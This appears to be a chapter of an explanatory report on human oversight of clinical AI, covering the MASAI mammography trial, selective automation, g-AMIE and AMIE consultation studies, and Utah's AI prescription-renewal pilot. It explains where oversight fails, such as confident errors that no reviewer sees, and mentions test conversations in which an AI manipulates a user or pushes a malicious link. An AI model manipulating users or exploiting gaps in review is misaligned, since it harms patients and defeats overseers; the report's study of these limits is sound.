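Sánchez notes that some of the strongest evidence that AI improves clinical work comes from breast screening. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and radiologists are scarce. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether an AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard double reading or to an AI-supported procedure.

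Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported procedure worked:

1. An AI system called Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
3. The radiologists can see the score from the start. After reading the images, they turn on the AI's marks, which highlight suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or more.
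4. They decide whether to call the woman back for further tests, and can refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. They have instructions to recall women whose scores are in roughly the top 1%, unless the AI's finding is an obvious false alarm.

Screening can't reveal the cancers it has missed, so the trial followed the women for two years and counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* in January 2026. The table combines these results with the earlier screening figures and the interval cancer counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

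| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44% because only 7.2% of examinations in the AI group scored 10 and went to two radiologists. The developer had calibrated the system to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, so even in a well-run trial the workload differed noticeably from the plan.

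### What non-inferiority establishes

MASAI mainly tested *non-inferiority*, which here meant whether the AI-supported procedure was acceptably close to double reading or better. In such a test, the investigators decide beforehand how much worse the new procedure could be and still be acceptable, then check whether the results rule out anything worse. In MASAI, this margin was 20% more interval cancers.

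The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the standard group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly met its target for non-inferiority, which required the upper end of the interval to be below 1.20. If the true ratio were 1.18, the AI-supported procedure would lead to about 3 more interval cancers per 10,000 women. The finding of non-inferiority offers little reassurance to a hospital that considers this increase too large, because it depends on accepting the 1.20 margin.

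The trial did not establish that the AI reduces interval cancers, because the range from 0.65 to 1.18 includes a large reduction, no change and a modest increase. The phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's headline is true of the counts, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues as saying that the study was not large enough to show superiority on this measure. If the upper end had been 1.25, the trial would have missed its target, but that wouldn't have shown that the AI was worse.

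Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the standard group. The increase is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the two groups started with similar numbers of cancers, most of those additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years without AI.

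Finding the additional cancers early is valuable if they would have become dangerous later, but some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found more cancers of several aggressive types and no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are a particular concern for overdiagnosis. However, low-grade tumours accounted for 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers. Results from later screening rounds would help show how many of the early diagnoses prevented advanced disease.

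### Sorting and assistance together

MASAI can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting, because the radiologists also saw the AI's scores and marks. Hernström and colleagues did this deliberately to create a "beneficial bias", in which a low score would make radiologists slower to recall a woman and a high score would make them more alert. The marks, the scores or the second reading of high-risk examinations could each explain some of the 76 additional cancers detected. To separate these effects, a trial would need other groups, such as one in which the AI chose which mammograms got a second reader but radiologists saw none of its output, and one in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the AI's marks.

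A radiologist read every examination, including those with the lowest scores. MASAI therefore supports dropping the second reader for more than 90% of women, but it didn't test letting the AI clear anyone by itself. Gommers says in a statement quoted by AJMC that the results do not support replacing health professionals, because the procedure still needs at least one radiologist.

The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women the AI placed in the extra-high-risk group, although their instructions were to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Recalling the other 400 or so would have raised total recalls by about 36%. Hernström and colleagues credit the radiologists' final say for keeping false alarms low. This is more encouraging than the laboratory experiments, in which radiologists often went along with wrong advice, but these radiologists were mostly experienced and worked in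 a system that recalls few women. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez cautions that the results may not carry over to other countries, AI systems or less experienced readers.

### Cancers that no radiologist would have seen

Another trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, did test full automation for low-risk mammograms. The investigators ran two procedures on the same 31,301 women. In the first, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the second, the AI cleared low-risk examinations by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI procedure removed two-thirds of examinations from human reading and found 15% more cancers, but also recalled nearly 15% more women.

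OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the two procedures together found 252 cancers. Only the AI procedure found 54 of them, and only standard reading found 24. The AI had rated 11 of those 24 as low risk, so no radiologist would have looked at them under the AI procedure. The trial caught these 11 because standard readers looked at the same images. In ordinary use, the clinic would have missed them until the women developed symptoms or came back for their next screening.

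These 11 cases are *confident errors*. Selective automation cannot catch them because it sends people only the cases in which the AI's confidence is below the threshold. Raising the threshold helps only with errors whose scores are close to it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that simulated selective automation gave the highest accuracy on one of its tasks, but warns that uncertainty scores cannot reveal every failure because of such errors. It suggests also showing people explanations or other evidence that could expose them, though this helps only in cases that someone reviews.

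Confident errors can become more common without anyone noticing. In the example with 1,000 files, suppose 100 of the 400 files in the top row come from a new scanner. The AI still reports 98% confidence on them but gets only 60 right. The clinic's total drops from 899 correct to 861, which is worse than the 870 the doctor would get alone, assuming the doctor reads the new scans as well as the old ones. The doctor still receives the same 350 files and can't tell from them that the AI is making more errors on the rest.

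A clinic can have a doctor check a random sample of automated cases, but this works poorly when the errors are rare. The AI in the *Nature Medicine* trial cleared roughly 20,000 examinations, and 11 of them contained cancers that the standard readers found. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 0.5 of these cancers on average, and the radiologist checking it could miss one, since most of the 11 were subtle. Following patients, as MASAI did, gives a much better count of missed cancers but takes two years.

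### People get the harder cases

Selective automation also leaves people with harder cases. The doctor in the example gets 87.0% of all files right, but only 80.6% of the 350 that the AI passes on. A clinic that assumed the doctor would stay at 87.0% would expect about 922 correct answers instead of 899. After a few months, it might also mistake the effect of harder files for a decline in the doctor's skills.

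The drop was much larger when Xu and colleagues selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, mostly the bottom 10% of each set. The accuracy of unaided participants' majority vote fell from 49.9% on all test questions to 35.2% on these. The AI's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 37.7%, so it was still slightly more accurate than people on the questions that were supposed to need human judgment. Even choosing the better of the two answers every time would have been right on only 53.3% of these questions.

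Xu and colleagues set a threshold for each type of question on 40% of the data and tested it on the rest. The best rules left 93% to 99% of questions to the AI, so they barely improved on its accuracy. An earlier study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), used a similar threshold to divide 1,918 fact-checking judgments between an AI and paid raters. Xu and colleagues cite its results as 87.7% accuracy for the AI alone, 80.6% for people alone, and 89.3% for the combination. People's accuracy was much closer to the AI's in that study, so there were probably more cases that they judged better than the AI did.

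The threshold also works only if the model tends to be more confident in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones. One test is to pick a correct and an incorrect answer at random and see how often the correct one has the higher confidence. With a useless score, this would happen half the time. On the hardest questions from across the benchmark, it happened about 81% of the time with GPT-5-mini's best score. But on conversations in which the model had to decide whether another AI was acting deceptively, all 39 versions of the score that Xu and colleagues tried were close to 50%. The model was right about 77% of the time on those conversations, but its confidence contained no information about which answers were wrong, so recalibrating the score can't help.

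People who received the difficult questions also relied on the AI that had passed them on. Participants who saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers adopted one of them 77% of the time when the AI's first choice was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When the first choice was wrong, participants who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, presumably because the second choice was sometimes correct, while those who rejected both were right 28.9% of the time.

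On these questions, participants who saw the suggestions did no worse overall than unaided participants. Many of the people who adopted a wrong suggestion would probably have given a different wrong answer without it. However, the suggestions made people less independent on questions that the system had sent them because the AI was unsure. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's prediction added little on the delegated cases, so a designer could reasonably hide it on such cases and ask people for a fresh judgment.

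A system could also send people the types of case they are good at, whatever the AI's confidence. Xu and colleagues found patterns in the types of question on which people and the AI disagreed. In one set of conversations, people spotted an AI assistant manipulating a user into finding a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini was better at spotting suspicious links. In a set of factual questions, all 12 that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only one simple search. Xu and colleagues found these patterns after seeing the results, and some rest on very few questions, so the patterns need testing on new questions.

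In another experiment, GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and asked participants for help with the rest. This worked fairly well for factual questions that needed several searches, but failed on all 17 conversations about deception. In one, an AI tutor giving gardening advice was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini broke the conversation into ten questions about topics such as weeds and groundcover plants, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

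## Can a doctor safely review an AI's consultation afterwards?

An AI that interviews a patient can also fail to ask an important question. This is a particular risk of asynchronous oversight, because a doctor who reads the conversation later sees only the patient's answers to the questions the AI asked.

In an ordinary appointment, one doctor takes the patient's history and then decides on a diagnosis and treatment. Under asynchronous oversight, the AI takes the history at a time that suits the patient, and a doctor makes the decisions later from the written record. The patient receives no diagnosis or treatment advice in between, so the AI's conclusions shouldn't affect care until a doctor has approved them.

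Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, using g-AMIE, a restricted version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). They based it on how experienced doctors oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who see patients themselves but in some places need a doctor to co-sign prescriptions, tests or referrals.

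### From the first message to the doctor's reply

Suppose a patient writes to g-AMIE about abdominal pain. g-AMIE first asks about the pain, other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Once it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks further questions to tell them apart. It then summarises the patient's answers, invites corrections, and explains that a doctor will read the transcript.

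g-AMIE must not give individual medical advice during the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues define such advice as a diagnosis, or a recommendation of tests, treatment or lifestyle changes, tailored to the patient. When one actor in the study asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities. Because a chatbot trained to be helpful may give advice when patients ask for it, a second AI agent checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice.

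A third agent then writes a *SOAP note*, a standard medical record with four parts. The Subjective part gives the patient's account, and the Objective part gives measurements such as temperature or test results. The Assessment ranks the possible diagnoses with reasons, and the Plan lists tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up. The agent also drafts a plain-language message to the patient.

A doctor opens the case in the "clinician cockpit", a screen the researchers designed with ten outpatient physicians. It shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the message before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

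In one of the study's cases, g-AMIE left pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and therefore ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor can catch a mistake like this by comparing the note with the transcript. But if g-AMIE had never asked where the pain was, the transcript might have contained no sign of the problem.

### Sixty scenarios with patient actors

Vedadi and colleagues selected medical conditions, and a laboratory that prepares clinical skills exams wrote 60 scenarios based on them. An actor played each scenario in three typed conversations, one with g-AMIE, one with an early-career primary care physician from a group of 20, and one with a clinician from a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice, and they wrote their own notes and draft messages.

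Twenty more experienced primary care physicians then reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing who had conducted the interview. Finally, 19 other physicians rated the results with the correct answers in front of them.

| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| "Red flag" questions covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
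| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Correct next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

g-AMIE did better than both groups of clinicians on most measures, and the actors preferred talking to it. The scores for leading diagnoses and next steps come from an AI grader built on the same model as g-AMIE, which might have favoured g-AMIE's style of answer. But the physician raters also preferred its diagnoses and plans. Plans were a weakness for everyone, since no group included even 40% of the next steps in the answer key.

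Raters found no reply in which g-AMIE definitely broke the ban on giving advice, but some were borderline. In one, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, "but for now, that's fine." A patient could take this as reassurance hours before a doctor reads it.

Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the table as a general ranking of AI and clinicians. None of the clinicians had trained for typed consultations or for taking a history without giving their opinions. Medical students often learn to form diagnoses as they ask questions, and physicians normally share their conclusions with the patient. One physician in the study told a patient to get a blood test before the reviewing doctor had approved it, which broke the study's rules but would be normal in a clinic. The researchers designed the procedure around the AI and think the study probably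 underestimates what clinicians can do. The study also had no group in which a doctor questioned the patient and made the decision in the usual way, so it can't show that asynchronous oversight is as good as an ordinary consultation.

Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than conducting a complete typed consultation. But the figure for complete consultations comes from an earlier study, and typing to a patient may take longer than talking, so the saving over an ordinary appointment is unknown. g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were much longer. In interviews, reviewing doctors described the editing as mentally demanding.

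### What the doctors' edits changed

Raters scored the notes before and after the doctors edited them, which directly tests whether the review helped. The edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios, worsened them in 13 and made no difference in 43. They improved the clinicians' diagnoses more often, in 12 scenarios for the early-career physicians and 10 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

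The reviewers therefore seem to have made about three of g-AMIE's diagnoses worse for every one they improved. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split this uneven would occur about 5% of the time, so the evidence of harm is suggestive but not strong. Vedadi and colleagues also point to *regression towards the mean* as a possible explanation. g-AMIE's drafts started with high ratings, some of them probably by luck, so a second rating would tend to be lower even if the edit had changed nothing important. Raters could measure this effect by scoring some unedited notes twice.

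Doctors often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for instance by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses. This might lower a note's rating without changing the patient's care. Other edits added tests or more urgent care. In one case, g-AMIE's note left out the patient's possible need for hospital admission, the kind of omission a reviewer should correct.

The plans had more room for improvement than the diagnoses, but the review did not reliably improve them either. Edits generally worsened g-AMIE's test recommendations, which had been a strength, and improved its follow-up recommendations. Vedadi and colleagues do not report how many plans improved or got worse overall, but they found no statistically significant improvement in the plans' appropriateness.

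The reviewing doctors were better at catching invented or misremembered facts. g-AMIE's notes had a 12.5% rate of such errors, compared with 21% for the early-career physicians and 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected these errors in g-AMIE's notes. The transcript was beside the note, so a doctor could check a doubtful statement without reworking the whole case.

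### A doctor watching each conversation

A doctor can also supervise the conversation as it happens. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tried this with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. One hundred adults with urgent-care appointments completed a typed conversation with AMIE up to five days beforehand, and 98 of them then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner. This version of AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses, as topics to discuss at the appointment, so a later review would have come too late to keep a harmful suggestion from reaching them.

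A physician watched each conversation through screen sharing and had to stop it in any of four situations:

- There was immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The conversation caused the patient significant distress.
- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

The supervising physician spoke to the patient straight afterwards and corrected any errors. The clinician who later saw the patient was always a different person, and received the transcript and a summary.

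No supervisor had to stop a conversation, but supervisors did sometimes step in. In their preprint, Brodeur and colleagues report three comments by supervisors. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and in the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. News reports on the version published in *The Lancet* in October 2026 give higher numbers. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* mentions one conversation with an invented statement and five to which someone added clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) says that physicians corrected or added to up to six.

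A hundred conversations are also too few to rule out a modest risk. If 3% of such conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The patients were relatively low-risk, because clinic staff had screened out emergencies and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints.

To judge AMIE's diagnoses, three physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record eight weeks after the appointment. AMIE's list included that diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases (90%), among the top three in 73 (75%) and in first place in 55 (56%). In 52 cases, however, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, and the clinician who recorded it may have already read AMIE's list. Accuracy was somewhat lower but still high in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed.

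Raters who did not know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses, or in the safety and appropriateness of their plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. With only 98 patients, the study doesn't establish that the two are equally good. It also doesn't compare AMIE with unaided clinicians, because the clinicians could read AMIE's transcript, as well as examine the patient and consult the medical record. AMIE had only the typed conversation. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) reports that Google has since tested AMIE in live video consultations, but only in simulated settings.

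The Boston study had a *single arm*, meaning that every patient received the same treatment, a supervised conversation with AMIE. Without a comparison group, it can't show whether AMIE improved diagnoses or whether the supervisors prevented any harm. Patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them less likely to challenge AMIE, for example with claims from the internet. The study also can't establish how safe the approach would be without such close supervision, as Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio. The researchers say the evidence does not yet support autonomous use.

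### What live and later review can catch

The two studies used different models, patients and rules, so comparing their results won't show which kind of review is safer. But the two procedures give doctors different opportunities to catch a mistake.

A live supervisor can act while the patient is still there. The supervisor who asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency got the answer immediately. Someone reading the same conversation the next day would have to contact the patient again, and the delay could be dangerous. g-AMIE's cockpit let doctors message the patient or request a follow-up consultation, but not question the patient directly. In interviews, the doctors asked for options such as calling the patient, scheduling tests or arranging emergency care.

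The reviewer has to notice when the AI has left out a question. For example, a patient might describe what sounds like heartburn, and the AI might never ask whether climbing stairs brings on the pain. Every answer in the transcript would fit heartburn, so the doctor would see the gap only if they thought of heart disease themselves. The AI's questions therefore limit what the reviewer knows about the patient, and its draft diagnosis may make other possibilities harder to think of.

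g-AMIE covered 64% of the red-flag questions on average, leaving three or four out of ten unasked. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician wouldn't ask all of them either. The raters, who knew the correct diagnosis, thought there was too little information in only 4 of the 60 cases, so most of the omissions may have been harmless. A doctor in a clinic has no answer key, though, and would find it harder to tell which omissions matter.

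Live supervisors can miss things too. In the Boston study, the supervisor did not stop a conversation that a doctor later rated "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious. A later review could not have prevented the patient's anxiety, but g-AMIE's ban on discussing diagnoses might have.

Later review gives a doctor time to reread the transcript, check the note against it and look things up. This helps catch errors that leave evidence in the record, such as the missing abdominal pain, but only if the doctor reads the record. In 16 of the 60 surveys that Brodeur and colleagues received from clinicians, the clinician had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. Those patients still saw a clinician who could question and examine them. A g-AMIE patient might receive a diagnosis without speaking to a doctor, so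 an unread transcript would be more dangerous.

Live supervision takes a lot of clinicians' time, however. Each patient in Boston needed one physician to watch the conversation and another clinician for the appointment. Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise at the telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner has to rate each reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. Doctors can correct mistakes sooner than they could in a review the next day, but the number of doctors available at the time still limits the number of conversations.

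### Does accountability make the review safe?

One argument for asynchronous oversight is partly that the doctor remains accountable for the decision. Accountability determines who must answer for a mistake, but it protects patients only if it also leads the doctor to find mistakes and correct them well.

Vedadi and colleagues told the reviewing doctors to act as though they would have to take responsibility for the patient's outcome. The doctors approved 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages, with or without edits, but independent raters judged the final decision appropriate in only 30 of the 60 cases. In 26 others, the raters thought the doctor had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 4 they thought there was too little information. So at least 26 of the 56 approvals were decisions that the raters did not judge appropriate.

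Many of these faults may have been minor, because raters judged the overall quality poor or worse in only 12 of the 60 cases. Doctors and raters may also have imagined different clinics, with different tests available. The ratings may undervalue a warning or an urgent referral that would rarely matter but could save a life, and sixty scenarios are too few to measure how often one would.

The reviewing doctors also had no training in this kind of oversight, and no real patient depended on their decisions. Training might improve their edits, but it is less clear that real responsibility would, since the physicians in Liu and Wu's experiment did no better when told they were fully responsible. Even a conscientious doctor can have automation bias or not think of the missing question.

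For now, a doctor's signature is weak evidence that the consultation was safe. A more direct test would remove a decisive question and its answer from some transcripts, then count how often reviewers noticed the gap and contacted the patient. The test should also include doctors who interview the same patients themselves, because they too would sometimes forget to ask the question.

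## What happens when an AI may act without approval of each case?

A patient who talks to g-AMIE gets no diagnosis or treatment until a doctor approves it. Utah has agreed to let an AI renew prescriptions, at first with a doctor's approval and later without it.

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026) presents a five-level scale that describes what changes when an AI may act without approval of each case. The examples in the table are invented, and all concern a patient who takes a drug for high blood pressure.

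| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The AI shows the physician when the patient last collected the drug |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The AI recommends a renewal, and the physician writes it |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The AI prepares the renewal and sends it once the physician approves |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The AI sends the renewal by itself if the drug and the patient meet fixed conditions |
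| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The AI manages the patient's blood pressure for months and changes the treatment as new readings arrive |

Liu and Liu draw two boundaries on this scale. The *action-enablement boundary* lies between A1 and A2, where the AI starts to prepare actions that are ready to execute. A physician at A1 who agrees with the AI still has to write the prescription, but at A2 a single click may send it. They therefore require explicit and informed authorisation of each case before the action is released. The *delegation boundary* lies between A2 and A3, where the AI starts to execute actions without anyone authorising each case at the time.

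A level applies to one task and one action within a workflow, not to a whole product. The same software could be rated A3 for renewals and A1 for dose changes. Rating them separately avoids the misleading averages of older autonomy scales. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical transition. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* distinguishes drafting an order from placing it, and recommends putting human oversight before serious or irreversible actions instead of adding a nominal review at the end.

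The scale can't show whether an AI is safe at a given level, and Liu and Liu don't claim that it can. They propose that a hospital record what the AI may do and under what conditions, and justify that authority with evidence from where it will be used. They also consider greater autonomy optional, so a hospital could reasonably stay at A1 or A2.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive particular state rules so that a company can test an AI product. In January 2026 it launched a pilot with Doctronic, a company that offers a medical chatbot and video visits with physicians. The Utah Department of Commerce called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI legally take part in prescription renewal decisions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*,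 2026). According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, including blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamins, and excludes controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers.

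A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient verifies their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The system checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a physician.
3. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
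4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. It escalates the case if the answers conflict, the case is too complex, or the patient may have a complication from the drug.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a physician. Unlike selective automation based only on confidence scores, this lets them both escalate cases that the AI classifies as straightforward.

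Physician review decreases over three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Level on the A0–A4 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | A2 |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy | A3 |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | A3 |

When phase two starts, the AI may act without approval of each case, even if nobody changes the software. A physician who finds a mistake then has to contact a patient who may already have taken the drug.

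Press accounts give thresholds that differ from those in the agreement. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The agreement requires 250 patients in total across nine drug classes, so the reported rule would have required at least 2,250 reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 10% of cases are checked in phase two, but the agreement requires review of all of them.

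The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum. Legion, another company in the programme, has stricter terms. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. The physicians who reviewed the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, on the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. The actual sample was small, but scaled up to 1,000 requests the percentages look like this:

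| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal appropriate | 655 |
| Renew | More information needed | 65 |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation overly cautious | 87 |

A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned and agreed with the AI on about two thirds of them. In total, 97% of the recommended renewals were considered appropriate by at least one physician.

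That procedure could only raise the figure, because no second physician looked for problems in the 91% that the first had approved. If second physicians had reviewed those too, and were about as strict as the first, they would have questioned some of them, amounting to roughly 6% of all recommended renewals. Both physicians would then have approved about 85%, not 97%. They would have agreed on 88%, counting the 3% that both questioned. This rough estimate fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, which reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

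The 91% is also less impressive than it looks because most requests are routine. If "overly cautious" means the physician would have renewed the drug, physicians favoured renewal in 742 of the 1,000 requests, so a program that approved everything would match their judgment 74% of the time. Doctronic's AI matched it on 848 requests, or 85%, so it separated some of the doubtful requests from the routine ones. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's 98% requirement, although the state may count agreement differently in that pilot.

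The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who may have judged every case fairly but work for a company that needs good results to reach the next phase. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a March critique by the health policy scholar Michelle Mello, who found no plans for independent evaluation. The state has since begun an independent review.

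### Why agreement with physicians is not the same as being right

An outside reviewer might still approve a dangerous renewal if the relevant fact were missing from the file. Physicians in the pilot used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. That information comes from the patient and from Surescripts, which lists the drugs a patient has received but not blood tests, blood pressure readings or a hospital's notes.

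For example, a patient might take chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the blood's salt balance. A hospital test last month showed a problem, but the patient doesn't mention it. The file shows regular refills and no complaints, so the AI recommends renewal. The reviewing physician sees the same file and agrees, which counts as a success in the pilot's results.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges this weakness and notes that missing records matter most in treating chronic disease, which the pilot covers. The Office still decided not to require a full health record, because an estimated 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and the requirement could exclude many of the people the service is for. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and document the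 reason if they refuse.

The Office also argued that the risk is limited because the permitted list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memo it proposed laboratory tests for patients on chlorthalidone and on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, all of which are on the list. The exclusion evidently didn't remove every drug for which a missing test could matter.

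In a letter to the licensing board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, argued that agreement rates alone cannot establish safety. It wanted evaluators to also count missed problems, medication errors and wrongly refused renewals. Evaluators could do this by giving independent physicians each patient's full medical record without the AI's recommendation, then comparing their decisions with the AI's. The state could also follow patients for several months to see whether harm followed the renewals, but it would need to compare them with similar patients who renewed in the usual way to tell how much of the harm the AI caused.

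### What 250 patients can establish

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

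Suppose that phase one ends after 250 patients, with one renewal each and no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is r, the chance of seeing none in 250 independent cases is (1 − r)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 1.2%. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 1.2%, or 1 serious error in every 84 renewals. The true rate could be far lower, but 250 renewals are too few to rule out a rate this high. At that rate, a service that handled 100,000 renewals a year would make about 1,200 serious errors.

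If no serious errors have occurred, the upper limit on their rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. If none occurred among all 1,250 patients in phases one and two, the limit would fall to about 0.24%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 cases without a serious error.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit after 250 patients doubles to 2.4%. The calculation also treats all drugs alike, although wrongly continuing a blood thinner is much riskier than continuing an unnecessary vitamin tablet. If only 5 of the 250 patients took the blood thinner apixaban and reviewers found no serious errors, the upper limit on the error rate for that drug would still be 45%. Requiring 250 decisions in each drug class, as Medical Economics described, would have partly solved this problem.

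The evidence also applies only to the version of the AI that physicians reviewed. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests after seeing which escalations were overly cautious. A looser version would approve some kinds of requests that the first version sent to a physician, so the earlier record would provide little evidence about how well the AI handles them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a similar warning from Mello, that vendors may make large changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it received at first.

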